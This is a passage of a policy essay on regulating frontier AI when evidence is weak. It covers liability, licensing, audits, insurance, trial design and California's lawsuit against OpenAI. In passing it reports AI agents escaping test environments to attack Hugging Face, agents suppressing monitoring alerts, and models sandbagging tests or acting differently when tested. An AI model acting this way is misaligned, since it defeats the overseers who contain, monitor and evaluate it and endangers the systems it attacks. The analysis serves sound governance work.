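| $10 billion | 90% | $9 billion | 90% |

Better evidence adds only four percentage points when the company has $1 billion, but 40 when it has $10 billion. Requiring AI developers to keep detailed logs, so that victims can prove their cases, will therefore do little to deter disasters unless the legislature also makes sure that the developers can pay.

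The shortfall affects decisions before any harm occurs. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million a year and would cut the yearly chance of the $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. It would save society $100 million a year on average, but the company in the first row only $5 million in expected payments. The threat of a lawsuit would not persuade that company to buy the safeguard. The company might still buy it to protect its reputation or keep its staff, so 5% probably understates the total pressure on it.

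### What a licensing body has to predict

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an influential case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model can fail, and that models can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and a regulator with enforcement powers, which might include licensing the release of frontier models and perhaps their development. They considered licensing suitable only for the riskiest activities, where weaker rules seemed inadequate.

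Some of the industry has moved towards this view. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it was "not obvious" what standards a testing regime should use. By June 2026 Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditing, quotes his proposal that officials should block or reverse a model's release if it fails to meet high safety standards, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

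A licensing body would have to predict what people will do with a model and whether its safeguards will stop them. It would also need a rule for when the evidence is inconclusive. US law requires the maker of a new drug to show that the drug is safe and effective. For chemicals already on the market, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 instead required the Environmental Protection Agency to show an unreasonable risk. The agency spent ten years working on a ban on asbestos, a known cause of cancer, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991 for insufficient evidence.

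The Active Site trial shows how much the burden of proof could matter for AI. If a developer had to show that its model does not double a novice's chance of completing the laboratory work, the model would be kept off the market, because the trial was too imprecise to rule out a doubling. If the regulator instead had to show that the model helps at all, the model could be released, because the trial did not show that either.

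Developers could run larger trials, but ruling out an effect takes many people. Suppose 6.6% of novices succeed without AI and the model makes no difference. By the approximation used for the Active Site trial, a developer would need about 220 people in each group, nearly three times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. A licensing body that required such proof before every release would in practice impose a long ban.

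In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) question whether licensing is feasible. Officials would need measurable criteria for when a general-purpose model is safe enough, and researchers have not agreed on any. An expensive licence could also protect the largest companies from competition, and regulators who depend on those companies for expertise may come to share their interests.

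These objections are strongest against a licence that certifies a model as safe in general. A narrower licence could require a developer to pass specific tests, such as showing that skilled attackers failed to get past its safeguards in a set number of attempts. This would leave some dangers untested, but officials could tell whether a developer had passed. They also wouldn't have to predict the total harm a model will cause, which no one can currently do with much confidence.

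Licensing only the release of a model would miss dangers that arise earlier. The main model in the Hugging Face attack, a prototype not meant for release, would not have needed a release licence. To prevent a similar attack, a licensing body would have to inspect the environment where a company trains and tests its models. It would need evidence about network isolation and monitoring, which a trial of uplift among novices would not provide.

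### What a plaintiff has to prove

In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that they suffered a harm, that the defendant caused it, and that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have. US civil courts generally require the plaintiff to show that each of these is more likely than not. The complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) combines negligence with strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The plaintiff still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

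Uplift trials can help prove causation, but an effect that would worry a regulator may not be enough for a court. Suppose someone uses a model to complete a dangerous laboratory task, and the only evidence of the model's role is the Active Site trial. The trial's pooled estimate is that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. By the same reasoning as for suicides after chatbot use, the chance that AI made the difference is 1 − (1 ÷ 1.42) ≈ 30%, if AI never turns a success into a failure. A court would usually require more than 50%, which would mean that AI more than doubled the success rate. The developer of a model that increased successful attacks by 42% could therefore escape liability in every case, even though the model had caused almost a third of them. The attacker's conversations with the model might change the result in a particular case, for example if they show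 that it corrected a mistake he had failed to fix for weeks.

Causation can be even harder to prove when a company is accused of failing to act. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report violent activity by the shooter on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If the court applies the ordinary test of causation, it will have to consider what the police would have done with a report and whether that would have prevented the shooting. It will need evidence beyond the conversations to decide either question.

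Trend series are more useful for the standard of care, because they can show that a developer should have expected a danger, even though they can't show that its model caused a harm. Hacking scores had risen so quickly that a company that tested an agent in 2026 could hardly claim to be surprised that it could hack. Earlier incidents and internal warnings are stronger evidence because they concern the defendant's own systems.

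Lawsuits can also produce evidence that companies would not give researchers voluntarily. During discovery, the pre-trial stage when each side can demand documents from the other, plaintiffs can ask for emails, safety tests and logs. Discovery is slow, and a settlement may keep the documents secret. But a licensing body could learn a lot from cases that become public, such as which warnings companies tend to ignore.

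### Charging for a disaster before it happens

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way for lawsuits to deter harms too large for anyone to pay for. He argues that courts should treat the development of some advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that victims would not have to show that the developer was careless. When a failure that could have caused a catastrophe causes a smaller harm, courts would add punitive damages to cover the risk of harm that the developer could not have paid for.

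Suppose a type of failure usually causes $10 million of harm, but one time in 1,000 causes a $100 billion disaster. The developer could pay only $10 billion of that, leaving $90 billion unpaid. Spread over 1,000 failures, the unpaid amount is $90 million per failure, so in an ordinary case the developer would pay $10 million in compensation and about $90 million in punitive damages. This would give it a reason to prevent the failure even though a full disaster would bankrupt it.

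The one in 1,000 chance is hard to estimate, and the damages depend on it. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the punitive damages should be $9 million, and if it is one in 100, they should be $900 million. A jury would need the same forecast of catastrophic risk that makes licensing difficult, and would have to get it from experts the two sides had hired. One advantage of Weil's proposal is that the failure has already happened, so the experts can study what went wrong instead of imagining it.

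US law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, so Weil's approach requires a change in the law. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The $90 million award is at that limit, and $900 million would be far above it. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. A defendant would surely argue that this also rules out charging it for people it might have harmed but didn't.

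A legislature could avoid some of these problems by charging developers a fee based on risk, but it would still need to estimate that risk. Weil's approach is most persuasive for failures that are frequent enough to study and closely related to the feared disaster, such as agents escaping from tests. For a biological attack, there may be no lawsuit over a smaller harm in which a court could charge the developer for the risk.

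### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

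California should easily be able to show that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI has said so, but it still has to prove several other things. To show a fraudulent practice under the Unfair Competition Law, the state must prove that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to deceive the public, though it does not have to find a customer who believed them and lost money. To show a nuisance, it must prove that the interference with the public's rights was substantial and unreasonable, so the court has to weigh the harm against the social value of OpenAI's conduct.

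Much of the case depends on what OpenAI knew. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Important evidence is likely to include the two alerts before the attack, on 27 June and 5 July, and OpenAI's admission that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) had criticized OpenAI in a multistate letter for failing to confirm that the supposedly isolated environment was isolated.

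OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls these "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Only the incidents that came before the Hugging Face attack and resembled it support the claim that OpenAI had warning, so the court will need the dates and details of each one. The total also doesn't show how often agents escape, though even rare escapes could be too many if a single one can damage a hospital.

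The state may find it harder to show that the harm was public. The known victims include Hugging Face and the Australian government, but the complaint also relies on possible future attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes some of the evidence for this future risk. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state is asking a court to judge a continuing risk, much as a licensing body would. Bonta wants an order that changes OpenAI's practices, so the judge may also have to decide which safeguards are good enough.

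OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness, particularly as the state drew on reports that OpenAI had published itself. If only companies that disclose their failures are sued, others will learn to disclose less. But the complaint would not be a complete defence even in a negligence case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugboats had sailed into a storm without working radios, the judge held that an entire industry can be careless.

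The potential penalties are hard to predict. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two named OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly deter a major AI company. But in some cases, California courts have counted every person who received a misleading statement. If the court counted a million people this way for each entity, the total would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but the state would have to show which profits those were.

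Other states have chosen claims that are harder to prove in individual cases. Florida's suit over ChatGPT includes negligence and strict liability and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). At least eight states allege that the chatbot harmed children or deceived adults, in some cases by coaching people to kill themselves. To win compensation for a particular death, a plaintiff must address uncertainty about what the person would have done without the chatbot. A state that seeks only penalties for misleading statements can avoid much of that uncertainty.

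### Disclosure and audits

Legislators can also impose duties that don't depend on a forecast of catastrophe or proof of harm. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties if they don't. The state then has to prove only that a company didn't follow its published framework. Even this can be disputed, and *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports an early disagreement over whether one of OpenAI's releases had complied. A company can also comply fully while committing to very little in its framework.

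Audits provide a more independent check. In the 1980s, auditors found that American Airlines' booking software put the company's own flights at the top of the results even when they were longer or more expensive. They could establish this from the software's behaviour, without finding a passenger who had bought the wrong ticket. Similarly, an AI auditor could find a flaw in a test environment before an agent used it to escape.

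The standard used in an audit determines what the audit can prove. Illinois requires auditors to report whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, where it has failed to comply, and how well its internal controls work. A developer with a weak safety framework could pass such an audit while selling a dangerous model. California's SB 813, which the governor has signed, is meant to address this with two levels of standards. In the version that the Assembly committee examined in July 2026, auditors would use a minimum standard to check compliance with state law and an advanced standard to identify systems that are substantially safer than the law requires.

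A new state commission, due by July 2027, would write both. Its advanced standards would have to cover whether the level of risk is appropriate given the likelihood and severity of harm. Checking compliance mostly requires documents and logs, but judging the level of risk also requires trials, capability tests and some forecast of misuse. Under the July version, failing to meet one of the commission's standards does not by itself make a company liable. A plaintiff would still have to prove the rest of the case, although a court might well find the failed audit relevant to whether the company took reasonable care.

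The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a seven-member commission could not have enough expertise to set standards for everything from healthcare to transport. The bill's author agreed to add two members chosen by the legislature, which addresses the governor's control over appointments but not the lack of expertise. Business groups also called the current supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". They have a point, but requiring audits by law would give people a reason to become auditors. A companion law, AB 1405, will create a state register of auditors.

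Companies that choose and pay their own auditors can influence them without an explicit threat. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, CalMatters reports. An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, suggests a remedy. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes how the researchers had some auditors assigned to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their pollution readings. These auditors reported more honestly than those hired directly by factories, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

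California may adopt a similar system. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a non-binding report the state published on 18 November, recommends that officials license AI auditors and consider assigning them to companies. It also recommends mandatory baseline standards and independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Testing at all three stages would cover unreleased models like the one in the Hugging Face attack. The legislature would have to pass new laws to make any of this compulsory, and members can introduce bills from 7 December.

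### Insurance and emergency powers

Compulsory insurance would deal with part of the 5% problem, because victims could collect more than the developer is worth. Insurers would also have a reason to charge careful companies less, if they could tell which ones were careful. But to set a premium, an insurer needs to estimate the chance of a loss. For a policy that pays $10 billion after a disaster, a yearly chance of one in 1,000 implies a basic premium of $10 million. If the chance could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the basic premium could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million, before the insurer adds anything for the uncertainty.

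Incident data can help insurers price common losses, such as the cost of cleaning up after an agent deletes a company's files, but they provide little help with disasters that have never happened. The US faced this problem with nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Plant operators now have to buy private insurance and, after a major accident, contribute to a shared fund. The law also caps their total liability. A similar arrangement for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another's safety, but the public or the victims would bear any loss above the cap.

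Emergency powers require evidence about what is happening now. The November report recommends letting the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI system, and CalMatters says this would apply when a company refuses to contain it. Logs showing that an agent was attacking a hospital's network could be enough to justify a shutdown, even if nobody yet knew why it was happening. Officials would not have to calculate the model's total risk. Because they would be acting on incomplete evidence, a good law would limit how long the shutdown could last before a court reviewed it.

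The report also proposes giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. Such a cap is harder to base on evidence, because officials would have to decide how much automation is too much before there was an attack or any other visible harm. The report recommends making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would at least give officials a data series to track. METR's uncertainty about how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic suggests that computing power alone would be a poor basis for a precise limit.

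Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut a model down. Officials could test this in advance by asking for a drill and timing how long every copy takes to stop. A drill covers only the copies that the developer controls, so it would help little with a model that people had already downloaded. Officials would also need a way to learn of an emergency without relying entirely on the developer's alarms, since OpenAI has found that its agents could suppress them. Reports from victims and records from data centres could give a separate warning.

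## When is it worth waiting for better evidence?

An official who orders an emergency shutdown has to act on incomplete evidence. For most other decisions about AI, officials could wait for another trial or another year of incident reports. Almost everyone in the debate agrees that AI policy should rest on evidence, but they disagree about what to do while the evidence is weak.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

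*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI models improve from month to month, but researchers need much longer to collect evidence about the risks, and a major law usually takes years. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or even harmful rules that can be hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open which mistake is worse.

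Some politicians have treated a lack of evidence as a reason to wait. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position that year, writing that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues quote both statements and argue that such a standard leads officials to neglect some risks, because the available evidence is biased.

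Part of the bias comes from what researchers can measure and what has happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the disaster on its tenth, and those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings. Companies also choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Casper and colleagues add that technology companies fund much of the research on AI, and compare this with the tobacco industry. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence".

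The comparison shows how people can misuse a demand for evidence, but some people who make it are sincere. Tran and colleagues also found little support for the idea that companies gain control of AI regulation through public comments alone. Businesses did not supply more technical information than other commenters, and universities and civil society groups cited more research. But public comments can't reveal what a company left out, which was the problem with Bing Chat.

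Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from process rules, such as a requirement for nutrition labels. They accept that a poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, disclosure of computing power and protection for whistleblowers.

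Bommasani and colleagues agree with much of this in their report for California. They write that evidence includes more than observed harms, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. They also recommend policies that generate evidence, such as incident reporting and access for outside researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers from around the world agree on, also calls for reporting systems that produce evidence. So the two camps mostly agree about process rules and differ over how much proof a burdensome restriction needs.

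Critics of process rules say that they burden developers and lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to meet the most burdensome requirements, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. This is a good answer for large developers, but even a cheap report wastes money if no official would act differently after reading it.

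### Would any result change the decision?

Health economists apply the same standard to medical research, in a method called value-of-information analysis. Evidence is worth its cost only if some possible result would change the decision. Its value is

value of a trial = expected cost of deciding now − expected cost of deciding after the trial

In an invented example, a new model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model will cause a $10 billion disaster unless its developer adds a safeguard that costs $100 million. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million, half the price of the safeguard. A regulator who had to decide now and cared only about average costs would therefore not require it. The safeguard pays for itself only if the chance of danger is above $100 million ÷ $10 billion = 1%.

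Now the regulator can order a trial for $1.9 million, which is what Active Site's trial cost. If the model is dangerous, the trial has a 70% chance of raising an alarm (its sensitivity). If the model is harmless, the trial has a 90% chance of not raising one (its specificity). The regulator will require the safeguard only if the trial raises an alarm.

| | Chance | Cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
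| Dangerous model, alarm | 0.35% | $100 million | $0.35 million |
| Dangerous model, no alarm | 0.15% | $10 billion | $15 million |
| Harmless model, alarm | 9.95% | $100 million | $9.95 million |
| Harmless model, no alarm | 89.55% | nothing | nothing |
| The trial itself | 100% | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
| Total | | | $27.2 million |

The trial cuts the expected cost from $50 million to about $27 million, even though roughly 97% of its alarms would be false. An alarm raises the chance of danger from 0.5% to 3.4%, well above the 1% threshold, so the regulator is right to respond by requiring the safeguard.

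If the initial chance of danger is 10%, the expected loss is $1 billion and the regulator should require the safeguard immediately. A trial would have no value here because neither result would change the decision. An alarm would strengthen the case for the safeguard, and no alarm would lower the chance of danger to 3.6%, which is still above the 1% threshold. With these costs, the trial is worth its price only if the initial chance of danger is between about 0.17% and 2.9%.

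A regulator therefore doesn't need to know the exact probability. This partly answers an objection from the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past data. If a regulator thinks the chance is between 0.3% and 2%, she should order the trial whatever the exact figure. But if experts' estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, she can't use the calculation to decide.

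A better trial can be useful where a poor one isn't. When the chance of danger is 10%, a perfect test would save $90 million, because the regulator could skip the safeguard in nine cases out of ten. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* explains that the value of perfect information is an upper limit on what research can be worth. Real studies leave some uncertainty and are usually worth far less, according to *Value of information*, which applied this kind of analysis to a medical trial that was still recruiting patients.

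Even a weak trial can be worth running. The Active Site trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the trial in the example had a sensitivity of 36% and a 5% false alarm rate, the expected cost at a 0.5% chance of danger would be about $39 million, still $11 million less than without a trial. The saving would come entirely from the cases where the trial raised an alarm. A result with no alarm would lower the chance of danger only from 0.5% to about 0.3%.

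### What waiting costs

The calculation so far assumes that the trial's result arrives immediately. Suppose instead that the trial takes a year, the model is in use meanwhile, and a dangerous model is equally likely to cause its disaster at any time in two years. Half the risk then falls before the regulator has the result. The expected cost with the trial rises from $27 million to about $45 million, and the trial saves only $5 million.

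The regulator could instead hold back the release until the trial ends. The trial would again save about $23 million, but the public and the developer would go without the model for a year. Holding it back is worthwhile only if each month of delay costs less than $1.9 million, and a frontier model is probably worth far more than that. An equally accurate hacking test that takes ten days would justify holding back a model worth almost $70 million a month, so a trial's speed can matter much more than its price.

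A third possibility is to require the safeguard first and reconsider it after the trial. Suppose the chance of danger is 2% and the developer pays for the safeguard evenly over the two years. Keeping it for both years costs $100 million. Requiring it during the trial and lifting the requirement if there is no alarm has an expected cost of about $88 million, compared with about $138 million for starting without it and adding it after an alarm. So in this case the regulator does best to require the safeguard early and use the trial result to decide whether to keep it.

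Climate economists face a similar choice about when to cut emissions. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that early action is better when people learn slowly and a climate tipping point could be near. By the same reasoning, the case for waiting a few days for a cyber test is stronger than the case for waiting a year for a laboratory trial, because models may improve a great deal in that year.

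Releasing a model can also produce evidence. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes this learning by doing from learning by waiting. A company that releases a model widely learns how people use it, but may not be able to reverse any harm that results. Waiting may reveal side effects that take time to appear, but everyone goes without the benefits in the meantime.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their mathematical model, an "adaptive speed limit" gives the public the best protection in the worst case. The regulator caps how far a technology may spread in each period and changes the cap as evidence arrives. For example, it might allow 10,000 users in the first month and a million in the third, unless a serious problem appears. Companies may go slower than the cap without penalty or reward. Going slower lets a company keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives,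 which also benefits the public.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The regulator must be able to measure how far the technology has spread and enforce the cap, and the company must know at least as much as the regulator. The proof also doesn't determine how high the cap should be for a particular AI model, so the regulator still needs evidence to set it.

A regulator who orders a pause also has to decide when it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies pauses when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. It notes that ending a pause once the risk falls below a ceiling leaves the length of the pause uncertain, while ending it on a set date leaves the remaining risk uncertain.

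### Releases that nobody can undo

Waiting is worth more when a mistake cannot be undone, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. If a trial finds signs of danger six months later, the developer cannot recall the weights, though hospitals and laboratories may still improve their defences in response.

A trial of a closed model, which runs only on its developer's computers, can also provide early warning about open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If a trial shows that a closed model is dangerous, officials may have only a few months to prepare for an equally dangerous open-weight model. A trial that takes a year to organise and run may finish after that model is public.

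A closed model stays under its developer's control only while its weights are secure. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A regulator who allows a release because the developer can later change the safeguards should also ask for evidence about the security of the weights.

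Some rules are also hard to undo. A badly designed safeguard can become an industry standard, and companies that have paid for it may oppose its removal. One remedy is to give an early rule an expiry date, so that the legislature has to look at the evidence again before renewing it.

### Building the safeguard before the alarm

The safeguard in the example was available immediately, but real ones take time to build. Righetti of METR argues that companies should start building them before a trial shows the need. He thinks recent classifiers for dangerous biology and chemistry questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Companies that start early can also test a safeguard under attack, learn from customers' complaints and adjust it to block fewer legitimate scientific questions.

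This argument depends on the cost of preparation. In the earlier example with a 0.5% chance of danger, building the safeguard might take six months and $5 million of its $100 million cost. If the developer starts only after an alarm, while the model stays in use, the delay adds about $8.8 million to the expected loss. If the developer builds the safeguard in advance, it wastes the $5 million whenever there is no alarm, or $4.5 million on average. Building early is better here, but it wouldn't be if preparation cost $50 million.

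Companies have sometimes adopted safeguards before they had proof that these were needed. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The Active Site trial's later result was too imprecise to rule this out either, so it doesn't show that the companies were wrong.

### Using trends, trials and incidents together

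Trends can help a regulator decide when to order a trial. Suppose experts think there is now a 0.05% chance that the best model is dangerous, and that the chance doubles every six months. The trial in the example would be worth its price from about 11 months from now until about 35 months from now. After that, the regulator should require the safeguard without waiting for a result. If the chance doubled every three months, the trial would be worthwhile only from about the fifth month to the eighteenth. If the trial took a year to prepare, preparation would then have to begin now for the trial to be of much use.

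Turning a trend in capability into a probability of danger is difficult. The regular trials that Righetti proposes would make it easier, because they would relate benchmark scores to the practical help models provide. If the trials showed that this help increases sharply above some score, officials could test models more thoroughly as their scores approach that level.

Incidents can then show what both the tests and the trials missed. Hacking benchmarks had shown that AI agents could break into computer systems. The attack on Hugging Face showed that they might also break into one nobody had told them to attack, which a measure of skill could not reveal. Researchers can recreate the circumstances of an incident in the next round of tests to see whether newer models behave the same way.

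Three sources of evidence are better than one only if they aren't all wrong in the same way. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some models have deliberately underperformed on tests. If a model does this, its benchmark scores will look reassuring, and so may the results of a trial in which an agent does all the work.

Treating dependent tests as independent can change a decision. If the chance of danger starts at 5%, with the same accuracy and costs as before, one test without an alarm lowers it to 1.7%, and the regulator should keep the safeguard. A second, independent test without an alarm lowers it to 0.6%, and the regulator could drop the safeguard. But if the second test would fail whenever the first did, and for the same reason, the chance stays at 1.7%, and a regulator who counted both results would remove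 a safeguard worth keeping.

Officials can reduce this danger by asking where each result came from. Two tests by one developer that use the same questions and prompting method deserve much less weight than a benchmark and a trial by separate groups. Real incidents are particularly useful for detecting models that behave well only in tests.

### Deciding in advance what a result will trigger

After a trial, people who dislike the result can usually find a reason to reject it. One way to prevent this is to make an if-then commitment, as described in Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A company or regulator names a "tripwire" capability, such as giving novices serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and says in advance what protections a model with that capability must have. People can agree on these protections even if they disagree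 about whether the danger is near. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposes six such capabilities.

A regulator could write such a rule for a laboratory trial. The hypothetical rule below uses the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the success rate without it.

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 2 | The developer must strengthen its safeguards within 30 days and may not publish the weights |
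| The whole interval is below 2 | The developer may relax these safeguards or publish the weights |
| The interval includes 2, or there is no result by the deadline | Existing safeguards stay, the weights remain private, and the developer must pay for a larger trial |

The interval in the Active Site trial ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result would fall in the last row. Without such a rule, one side could cite the trial as proof of safety while the other dismissed it as too small. The rule also gives a developer that wants to publish its weights a reason to pay for a large trial promptly. A legislature that worried more about needless restrictions could let developers publish after an inconclusive result, but it would have to make that choice openly, before anyone knew the result.

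*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that officials may need to act on interim test results rather than wait for a full study, because a failure in one AI system can spread quickly to others. The regulator should set the standard for interim results in advance. If researchers check a trial's data five times and apply the usual 5% standard each time, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. A stricter standard for the early checks would prevent this increase and still allow a quick response to a dramatic result.

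A fixed rule can also become outdated. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to change a threshold's value and replace the measure. Policymakers could make these changes on a schedule, before the next trial begins, so that no one can choose a measure to suit a known result. The rule should also set how long a reassuring result remains valid. The result might apply to later models only until their benchmark scores exceed the tested model's by a set amount.

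Several AI companies have adopted if-then commitments, but they set the conditions themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites METR's finding that companies' policies have no common threshold for a dangerous capability, so the same test result could lead one company to hold back a model and another to release it. Companies can also change their commitments on their own. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting without its competitors. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025, since updated), METR's policy director worried that giving up clear thresholds could let risk grow gradually without setting off an alarm. A law that applied the same thresholds to every developer would address Anthropic's stated reason, at least within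 one country, because no company covered by it could gain an advantage by ignoring a result.
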